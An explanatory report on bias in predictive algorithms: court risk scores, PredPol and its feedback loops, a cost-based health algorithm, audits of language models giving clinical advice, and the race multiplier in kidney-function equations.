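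"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The algorithm could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious.

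This seriously challenges the claim that risk scores must entrench inequality. If human decisions are that inconsistent, a tool trained on imperfect arrest and court records could still leave Black defendants better off than they are now. But the simulation replaced judges with the algorithm, while real courts use risk scores only to advise judges. Stevenson and Doleac also doubt that all the judges' apparent mistakes were mistakes. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may have predicted the risk correctly but decided that a teenager should not be in jail. The law in Kleinberg's setting required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which weakens this objection, but Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too.

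### Two randomised trials of the PSA

The best evidence on how advice changes decisions comes from randomised trials. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presents the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first real-world trial of how risk scores affect judges. The judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases, but not in the rest. A later trial in four Utah counties used a similar design. The table shows the share of defendants whom the tool recommended releasing without cash bail (a deposit required to go free before trial) and the share whom judges released without it.

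| | Tool recommended no cash bail | Judges without the tool | Judges with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, 1,891 cases | 64% | 75% | 74% |
| Utah, 9,855 cases | 65% | 18% | 24% |

In Dane County the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) made almost no difference to the overall rate. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data and found that judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases when they could not see it and 76% when they could. Seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate, either overall or separately for white and non-white defendants. According to a summary in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), judges who saw the PSA were more lenient with women, while their decisions about men hardly changed.

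According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, replacing Dane County's judges with the PSA would have made decisions worse by imposing cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. This pattern was strongest for non-white defendants. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts. Much more capable models have appeared since, so that result is weak evidence of what a current model would recommend.

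Utah's judges were far stricter before the PSA was introduced. They decided from paper files shortly after the arrest, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. With the PSA, they released about 5 more defendants in every 100 without cash bail, a statistically significant increase. The tools recommended leniency at almost the same rate in both places, so the difference between them came mostly from the judges. In Utah the advice was more lenient than existing practice and moved decisions towards release, whereas following it in full in Dane County would have meant more cash bail.

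A rise in releases could narrow or widen the racial gap, depending on which defendants are released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who completed their review before the Utah results appeared, concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also cite a systematic review of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal effects by race or ethnicity, although the reviewers complained that there were few good studies.

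The evidence does not show that risk scores generally make courts either more unequal or fairer. Racial gaps grew in Kentucky and in the Virginia courts most responsive to the scores. In Dane County, judges' decisions did not measurably change for either racial group. The large reductions in disparity come from a simulation that no court has put into practice.

### Objections that do not depend on race

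Narayanan thinks the argument over disparities between groups has crowded out other questions about justice. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Officials would still have been using COMPAS to help decide whom to jail before trial because of crimes they might commit. Critics of that practice say the state should treat people as responsible agents and not punish them in advance. Adjusting the error rates would not answer this objection, because it applies to every defendant.

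Courts detained people as dangerous long before they had software, so this is partly an objection to bail law rather than to COMPAS. But Narayanan also worries that risk tools may be a stopgap that delays deeper reform, though he concedes this is hard to test. He is also concerned about inequality, because jailing a person harms their family and neighbours too. Communities that already have many people in jail therefore suffer more of the harm, even if the program makes errors at equal rates.

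He also points out that defendants may be unable to understand or challenge a score. This was the main issue in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016, less than two months after ProPublica published its investigation. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and mentioned his high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the company kept its formula secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

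The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the program rates minority offenders as high-risk too often. Loomis did not get access to the formula, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

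## Police patrol predictions and the data they produce

Arrest records depend partly on where the police patrol, which is a problem for risk scores that use rearrest as a label. Some police departments use software to decide where to patrol. The software predicts crime from records of past crimes, and the patrols then produce new records. If officers find more crime wherever they spend more time, the software may keep sending them back to the same places, even if other places have just as much crime.

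The best-known program of this kind was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, released in 2011. According to The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, PredPol marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map for officers to patrol during a particular shift. It used the type, place and time of past crimes, but no data on race.

The method comes from earthquake forecasting. A burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the predicted crime rate in an area at time t as

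λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over its past crimes. A crime at time tᵢ raises the predicted rate by an amount that fades with time, faster when ω is larger. Over all future days, each crime adds a total of θ crimes to the forecast. Officers go to the areas with the highest predicted rates. Ensign and colleagues point out that because the program has only police records, it predicts where incidents will be recorded, which may not be where most crime happens.

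### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. Drug use can be estimated without police records because a national health survey asks people about it. The study combined this survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's real demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

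Lum and Isaac then worked out which areas the algorithm would have flagged on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all these groups.

One objection is that people do not always commit drug crimes near home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replied that about 65% of the incidents in the data involved possession, and that selling is less likely than possession to happen near the offender's home. This answers only part of the objection, because officers may also find drugs on someone far from home.

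In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and they added those crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted rates in the targeted areas increasingly exceeded those elsewhere. As HRDAG points out, this result does not depend on the estimates of drug use, but it does depend on the assumed 20%, and no officer actually patrolled the flagged areas. Lum and Isaac acknowledged that human analysts often use the same records and have often produced unequal policing. The simulation therefore shows that PredPol could reproduce a disparity, but not that it would be worse than the analysts.

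### How two extra records can direct the police

Ensign and colleagues explained the feedback loop with a simple model. As an illustration, suppose two areas, Riverside and Hillside, have equal amounts of crime. The police record crime only where they patrol, and Riverside happens to start with 12 recorded crimes and Hillside with 10. One officer visits one area each day and is equally likely to find a crime in either.

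If the officer always goes to the area with more records, they never visit Hillside. Each crime they find adds to Riverside's total, while Hillside's stays at 10. If they find a crime every other day, after 100 days Riverside would have about 62 records and Hillside 10, and Riverside would seem to have six times as much crime.

A department could instead choose the area at random, in proportion to the records. Riverside's chance of a visit is then 12/22, or about 55%. Ensign and colleagues represent this rule as an urn with 12 red balls and 10 black ones. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the visit turns up a crime. Riverside's expected share of the records after the next discovery is

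12/22 × 13/23 + 10/22 × 12/23 = 12/22

The expected share is exactly what it was before, and it stays the same after every later discovery, so on average the rule neither widens nor corrects the initial difference. In any one city, however, the share drifts up or down at first and then settles, because each new record changes the share less as the total grows. By a known theorem about urns, the final share is a random draw from a Beta(12, 10) distribution. Riverside has about a two-in-three chance of ending up with more than half the patrols and a 31% chance of getting more than 60%. Hillside's chance of getting more than 60% is 8%.

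Real departments have far more than 22 records. If Riverside started with 1,200 records and the other area with 1,000, Riverside's share would very probably settle between 52% and 57%, so the police would preserve the old disparity almost exactly. If officers instead tossed a coin to decide where to patrol, they would find about the same amount of crime in each area, and Riverside's share of the records would gradually approach 50%.

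When patrols are assigned in proportion to recorded crime, small differences in true crime lead to much larger differences in patrols. Ensign and colleagues show that if an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. PredPol was closer to a rule of always patrolling the area with more recorded crime, because officers went only to the areas with the highest predicted rates.

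### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues proposed leaving some of the crimes that officers discover out of the data, and discarding a larger share in areas the police visit more often. In the example, the department would discard 12 of every 22 crimes found in Riverside and 10 of every 22 found in Hillside. The chance that the next visit adds a Riverside record is then proportional to 12/22 × 10/22, and the chance that it adds a Hillside record is proportional to 10/22 × 12/22. The two chances are equal, so the records move towards an even split.

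The correction also works when crime rates differ. If s is Riverside's share of the patrols, and λ_R and λ_H are the true crime rates in Riverside and Hillside, new records arrive at rates proportional to s × λ_R × (1−s) in Riverside and (1−s) × λ_H × s in Hillside. Both expressions contain s × (1−s), so the ratio of the two recording rates equals the ratio of the true crime rates.

| How the officer chooses an area | Riverside's long-run share of patrols |
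|---|---|
| Always the area with more records | 100% |
| In proportion to records | Random, 55% on average |
| In proportion to corrected records | 50% |
| Coin toss | 50% |

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, initially 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected model eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected model moved towards the right share. The correction also kept PredPol's own forecasts close to the right ratio on average, although they remained noisy.

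The correction works only if both areas keep getting some patrols and officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If the department always patrolled the area with the larger record, it would discard everything found in Riverside and learn nothing about Hillside. If officers search people in Riverside more aggressively and find twice as large a share of its crime, two-thirds of patrols will go there even after the records are corrected. Ensign and colleagues concede that their solution might not work when discovered crime doesn't track true crime, and that there is considerable evidence that crime records are skewed.

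### Crimes that victims report

The department must also know which crimes officers discovered and which the public reported, because the correction applies only to discovered crimes. A victim can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, so reports from the public weaken the feedback loop. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight in the Oakland example, the patrols still settled at the wrong share, but the error was much smaller. Their formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, compared with the correct 56.7%.

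Victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that police learn about, while officers on the scene report about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). If discovered crimes had a weight of 6% in the Oakland example, the formula would give 56.9%, which is almost exactly right. The loop is therefore a serious problem for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, but probably a small one for burglary.

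PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company advised departments not to include drug crimes, but some departments did. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions.

Crime reports from the public can also be biased if people in some areas report a smaller share of crimes than people in others. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated this using survey data from Bogotá, Colombia. The predicted hot spots shifted from districts with high crime but low reporting to districts where people reported more. Such errors can harm poor neighbourhoods by bringing them too many patrols or by leaving them with too little protection.

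### The Los Angeles trial

Police in Los Angeles tested the software in a randomised trial in three of the department's divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst picked them on the others. Officers did not know which kind of map they had. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes this trial and another with the police in Kent, England.

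In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the Los Angeles arrest records to look for racial bias. They found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across the divisions or within the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise.

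This study is the best field evidence on whether policing became more unequal under PredPol than it was under the analysts the software replaced. It suggests that policing did not, at least in the short run. According to The Markup, the researchers were PredPol's founders, so they had an interest in the result.

The trial could not detect several kinds of harm. If both kinds of map sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, comparing them would not have revealed it. Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops or searches that did not end in arrest. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, and only 1.6% of these are arrests. The researchers thought it unlikely that stops had risen without a rise in arrests, but they could not rule it out.

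Feedback would also have been hard to detect because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so a crime that officers recorded on one kind of day could influence both kinds of map afterwards. The trial tested the software on burglaries and car thefts, most of which victims report, so the feedback loop should be weak for these crimes. Brantingham and colleagues warned that the results might not hold for arrests or for crimes where officers have more discretion.

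The trial also suggests that patrols can reduce crime, an effect the urn model leaves out. Crime fell by an average of 7.4% when officers used the algorithm's maps and 3.5% when they used the analysts'. If patrols prevent burglaries, victims in patrolled areas will report fewer of them, which should lower the next forecast and counteract the feedback loop. It is less clear whether the algorithm's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, calls the difference statistically significant, but Brantingham and colleagues wrote that the estimates were too imprecise to show a difference.

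Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, used Baltimore crime records to simulate and compare the longer-run effects of PredPol and ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest. Both methods developed feedback loops over 300 simulated days. PredPol had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of eight settings, and officers following it detected the most crime in seven.

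Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's advantage might not last, because its bias grew faster. On one of their measures, however, the racial gap usually changed fastest under a hot-spot map based only on the past month's crimes. In some settings patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods, so a feedback loop does not always reinforce the disparity that critics expect.

### The leaked predictions

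In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo published an analysis of 5.9 million real PredPol predictions, which a Gizmodo journalist had found on an unsecured server. The predictions covered 38 American cities and counties. In 32 of these places, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 27, they had a higher proportion of low-income households. The pattern was clear across the whole set but weak in a typical city, where the correlation between a neighbourhood's number of predictions and the Black share of its residents was 0.16.

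PredPol replied that residents of the heavily targeted neighbourhoods reported more crime. This may well be true, but differences in how often victims report crimes could exaggerate the differences in crime. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found in 2012 that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than white and richer ones to report a crime. The leaked data cannot show how much of the targeting reflects crime and how much reflects reporting or past policing.

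By then, the company had reason to expect the disparity. In 2018 a team led by one of its founders had simulated PredPol in Indianapolis. Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The team found a way to reduce the disparity with some loss of accuracy. The chief executive said PredPol did not adopt it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. He also said the company had not sent the study to its police clients, since it was independent academic work.

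These predictions could widen inequality only if officers acted on them, and many apparently did not. The Markup found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the places that supplied arrest data. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never shared the predictions with individual officers. Of the 13 departments that replied to The Markup's questions, 11 had stopped using the software.

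Officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, said they had never used PredPol to direct patrols. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of the software's predictions for the town with crime reports, and fewer than 100 matched. Most predictions had to be wrong, because the software made about 80 a day and the town never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. A fairer test would have compared the predictions with randomly chosen areas or an analyst's choices, which The Markup did not do.

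### After PredPol

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and in 2023 The Markup reported that the company would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to Resource Router, a patrol-planning product. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime-prediction code.

Interest in predictive policing has outlasted the company. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review from the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports mixed results for predictive policing but describes transparent systems as promising when police test them and use them with safeguards. It presents such systems as a natural extension of hot-spot policing, which has much stronger evidence behind it.

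Some newer systems select people instead of places. According to a September 2026 Techdirt post, the news site 404 Media reported that secretive units in the US Border Patrol analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Police can find contraband only in the cars they stop and search. If the units use the results of these searches to choose the next drivers, they could create the same feedback loop as in the urn model, with types of driver in place of neighbourhoods.

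## A health programme that used past spending to measure need

Medical bills cover only the care that patients receive, just as police records cover only the crimes that someone discovers or reports. A sick person who cannot get to a doctor generates no bill. A widely used American algorithm nevertheless ranked patients for extra care by their predicted costs, and so placed many Black patients below white patients who were no sicker.

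### How the hospital chose patients

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes for people with complex health needs. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, these programmes give chronically ill people access to specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits. Places are limited, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. The magazine reported that such tools score more than 200 million Americans.

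*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital. The paper did not name the tool, but the news site Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro. Its developer is Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all of whom had insurance. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical spending in the next. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but the algorithm did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

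### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues had patients' diagnoses and laboratory results as well as their bills, so they could compare the programme's scores with how ill people were. By contrast, researchers could not check COMPAS scores against actual reoffending.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Using earlier studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

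However, the scores were about right as predictions of spending for both groups. Black patients with the median score went on to have costs of $5,147 a year, and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer could have defended the scores as roughly calibrated for cost, much as Northpointe defended COMPAS.

The scores predicted cost accurately but understated how ill Black patients were, because the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients averaged $1,801 less per year. It was lower for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

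Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Even people with insurance may lack transport, childcare or time off work. Black patients trust the health system less on average, and some doctors treat them differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

Counting who got a place would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm seemed to favour Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the hospital automatically identified. But they were also much sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions each compared with 1.2 for white patients.

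### Two equally ill patients

Suppose Ruth and Diane each have five chronic conditions. Ruth lives near a clinic and has paid sick leave, and her care costs $2,000 a year for each condition. Diane has to take two buses to the clinic and loses pay whenever she goes, so she skips some appointments. Her care costs $1,500 for each condition.

A perfect cost model would predict $10,000 for Ruth and $7,500 for Diane. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000, Ruth gets a nurse, but Diane would need a sixth condition to qualify.

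The model predicted both bills correctly, so a more accurate one would not help Diane. Leaving out race does not help her either, because the model can predict her low spending from her past claims. Some medical formulas include race on purpose, but adding it here would have made little difference. At a given score, Black patients' costs were only 3–4% higher than white patients' costs, so including race in the cost model would have raised Black patients' scores by only about that much.

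Diane may also have trouble getting a place in later years. The programme might have helped her get to the clinic more often. If she keeps missing appointments without that help, her bills stay low, and those bills go into her next score. This would be a feedback loop, although the study did not measure one.

In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024), Coots, Linn and colleagues call this problem *label bias* and argue that an algorithm should be judged by its effects on patients, rather than by its inputs or by statistics such as selection rates. The hospital's algorithm supports their argument because it passed over sicker Black patients for healthier white ones, even though it did not use race, was roughly calibrated for cost, and selected Black patients at a higher rate than white ones.

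### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. All three excluded race and differed only in the label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

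| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients then accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme is meant to save money. But care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care. Even a hospital whose only aim was to save money might therefore do better to predict avoidable costs, which would also select more Black patients.

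The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a different simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at that cut-off were equally ill. The simulation never brought in sicker white patients from below the cut-off. It also used patients' recorded illnesses, which a real system would have to predict. The 46.5% figure shows how large the disparity was, but 26.7% is a better guide to what the hospital could have achieved with a new label.

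Recorded illness is also an imperfect label, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. The records therefore probably miss more illness among people who seldom see a doctor.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the developer then kept the same inputs but trained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test used existing data and did not change any patient's care, but they planned to include improvements like this in a future version.

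There is no sign that anyone wanted to disadvantage Black patients. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they did it. But the harm was foreseeable. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

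### Who actually joined the programme

In the hospital's enrolment records, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. The researchers simulated other ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the places go out | Black patients among those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores, at actual enrolment rates | 18.3% |
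| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% |

Doctors could have used their own judgement to enrol sicker patients whom the algorithm had ranked too low. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance.

The researchers observed the scores, illnesses, bills and enrolments at a working hospital, which makes this stronger evidence than the Oakland policing simulation. But they simulated the results for other labels and enrolment rules, and nobody tested whom doctors would have chosen without a score. The algorithm probably left a wider gap than one trained on illness would have, but it is unclear whether it was worse than doctors alone. The study also did not measure whether patients who missed out became sicker as a result.

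### Is spending still the label?

After the study came out, New York regulators asked Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It is unclear what Impact Pro predicts now.

Predicting cost is still common elsewhere. An April article in the trade publication HIT Consultant (2026) criticised many tools for mainly showing which patients were expensive in the past. The article promotes a vendor's approach, which still estimates future cost but adds the severity of disease. *About RSST*, a page from California's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS), likewise says that most traditional models flag only people with high costs or high needs.

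Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, also predicts spending, but to decide how much to pay private insurers. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* warns that the formula can perpetuate disparities because it learns from past spending. The formula does not choose which patients get a nurse, but it could affect patients indirectly if it is unfair.

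California has developed an alternative for Medi-Cal, its public insurance for people on low incomes. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes 13 models, trained mostly on claims from more than 15 million people. Some predict adverse events, and others predict who will miss recommended care. A patient like Diane, for whom a cost model would predict low spending, could count as high-risk here because she is not using the services she needs.

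The department aimed to flag no more than about 10% of members. In tests on past data, more than half of the adults the system flagged had one of the predicted outcomes within a year, but it flagged only 23% of all adults who had such an outcome. The department also compared performance by race, ethnicity, language, age and sex, and its chosen cut-offs met its equity standard in all but one subgroup of adults and one of children. It plans to require insurers to assess everyone the system flags as high-risk. In August 2026 the system was still awaiting formal adoption, so there is no evidence yet of its effect on patients.

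### Language models and the patient's background

Doctors have also begun to consult language models. Researchers usually test these for bias by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the patient's described background. Impact Pro would have passed this test for race, because race was not one of its inputs. The test cannot detect whether unequal access to care has distorted the medical record given to the model.

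A study in *Nature Medicine* tested nine AI models on 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and no further tests more often for those with low incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

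Other studies have found similar differences in mental health recommendations. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* analysed 136,000 responses from ten models and found that the odds of a mental health recommendation were about 1.5 times as high for low-income patients as for the control group. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, a system that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of American doctors use daily. Its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across groups, but it recommended mental health screening in 78–87% of responses about homeless patients, compared with 9% when the case gave no background.

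Some of these differences may be justified. Homeless people have higher rates of mental illness, so a doctor might reasonably screen more of them. It is harder to think of a medical reason why a patient's income should affect whether they get a CT scan.

An evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, found no statistically detectable effect of race, gender or barriers to care on its advice about how urgently to seek help. TechBriefly's *chatgpt health fails to triage 52 of true emergencies* (2026) reports that the results did not rule out differences large enough to matter. The tool's more obvious problem was that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

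Language models also change their answers at random, and an audit can mistake this for bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a test in which a clinical system changed its action 8.7% of the time when researchers reran the same prompt. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit by the same two researchers, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. These figures mean little unless we know how often the decisions would have changed anyway. *Compared to What?* (2026) reanalysed another triage study and found that changing the patient's gender had no more effect than paraphrasing the case.

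The same caution applies to a 2026 audit of dental X-ray assessments, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*. When researchers added demographic details to the prompts, GPT-5.4 changed its treatment plan in 9% of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2%. Pain management recommendations hardly changed in any of the three models.

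Young and Matthews measured the random variation directly. They studied pain treatment because doctors often treat pain unequally. In one study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models, on 56 written cases. They varied the patient's race and sex by stating them or suggesting them through a name.

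None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Changing the patient's identity altered a model's answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did. A weaker correction, applied within each model, left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. A 2026 audit that varied only names and included medical triage also found no reliable differences.

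This is good evidence that these models do not rate pain differently by race or sex in short written cases. The evidence on opioids is less precise. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, 229 of 238 comparisons ruled out a gap of 10 percentage points or more in how often a model offered an opioid, so most gaps were probably smaller than the one between men and women in the emergency study. But about half of the model set-ups offered opioids to nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap.

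Recommendations varied much more between models than between patients. Given the same clinician-written cases about a white man, one model recommended the high opioid dose 6% of the time and another 93%.

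## Race adjustment in kidney function tests

Although the hospital algorithm that ranked patients by cost did not use race, a routine kidney test openly did for more than twenty years. American laboratories multiplied the result by a fixed number if the patient was Black, which made the patient's kidneys look healthier.

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly requires an infusion and timed blood and urine samples, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that shows up in an ordinary blood test. Creatinine levels rise when the kidneys are failing, but they are also higher in people who have large muscles or eat a lot of protein. The formula for the estimated rate, or eGFR, includes the patient's age and sex,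 which are meant to account for these differences.

### One blood test, two results

The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, a research group, published a widely used version in 2009. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

Suppose a 50-year-old man has a creatinine level of 3.6, which is four times 0.9. His eGFR is 141 × 4^(−1.209) × 0.9929^50, or 18.5. If the laboratory has recorded him as Black, it multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 21.4.

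The difference matters because a GFR of 20 is a threshold in the American rule for kidney transplants. According to Howell (2023), *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, adults start to build up waiting time when they are registered and have a GFR of 20 or less, or when they begin regular dialysis, whichever is earlier. More waiting time means higher priority. With the same blood test result, the man in the example could start his wait if he were white but not if he were Black.

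*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) cites a study of 1,658 Black Americans, which estimated that they would have reached an eGFR of 20 about 1.9 years sooner without the race multiplier.

### Where the multiplier came from

The first version, published in *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999), was an attempt at better prediction, as the title suggests. The researchers had data on 1,628 kidney patients from a study of diet and blood pressure, including direct measurements of GFR. They found that Black patients had a higher GFR on average than white patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. Their equation multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.180, and a later four-variable version used 1.212.

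To explain the difference, they said that Black people have more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues object that the studies behind this claim used convenience samples and had no validated way to measure muscle. One of them, from 1978, was a study of children. In the kidney data, only 187 of the patients were Black, and study staff had assigned everyone's race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at their skin.

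The 2009 equation had better support, with data from 8,254 people, about 2,600 of them Black. The Black participants' measured GFR was 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the multiplier described a real pattern in the data, whatever its cause. But many of the Black participants came from a trial of people with high blood pressure that excluded anyone with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease. Nearly half the people in that trial had incomes below $15,000 a year.

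The pattern did not hold everywhere. Equations with the multiplier performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and overestimated kidney function in Black people living in Europe. If the difference were a general trait of people with African ancestry, it should have appeared in these groups too.

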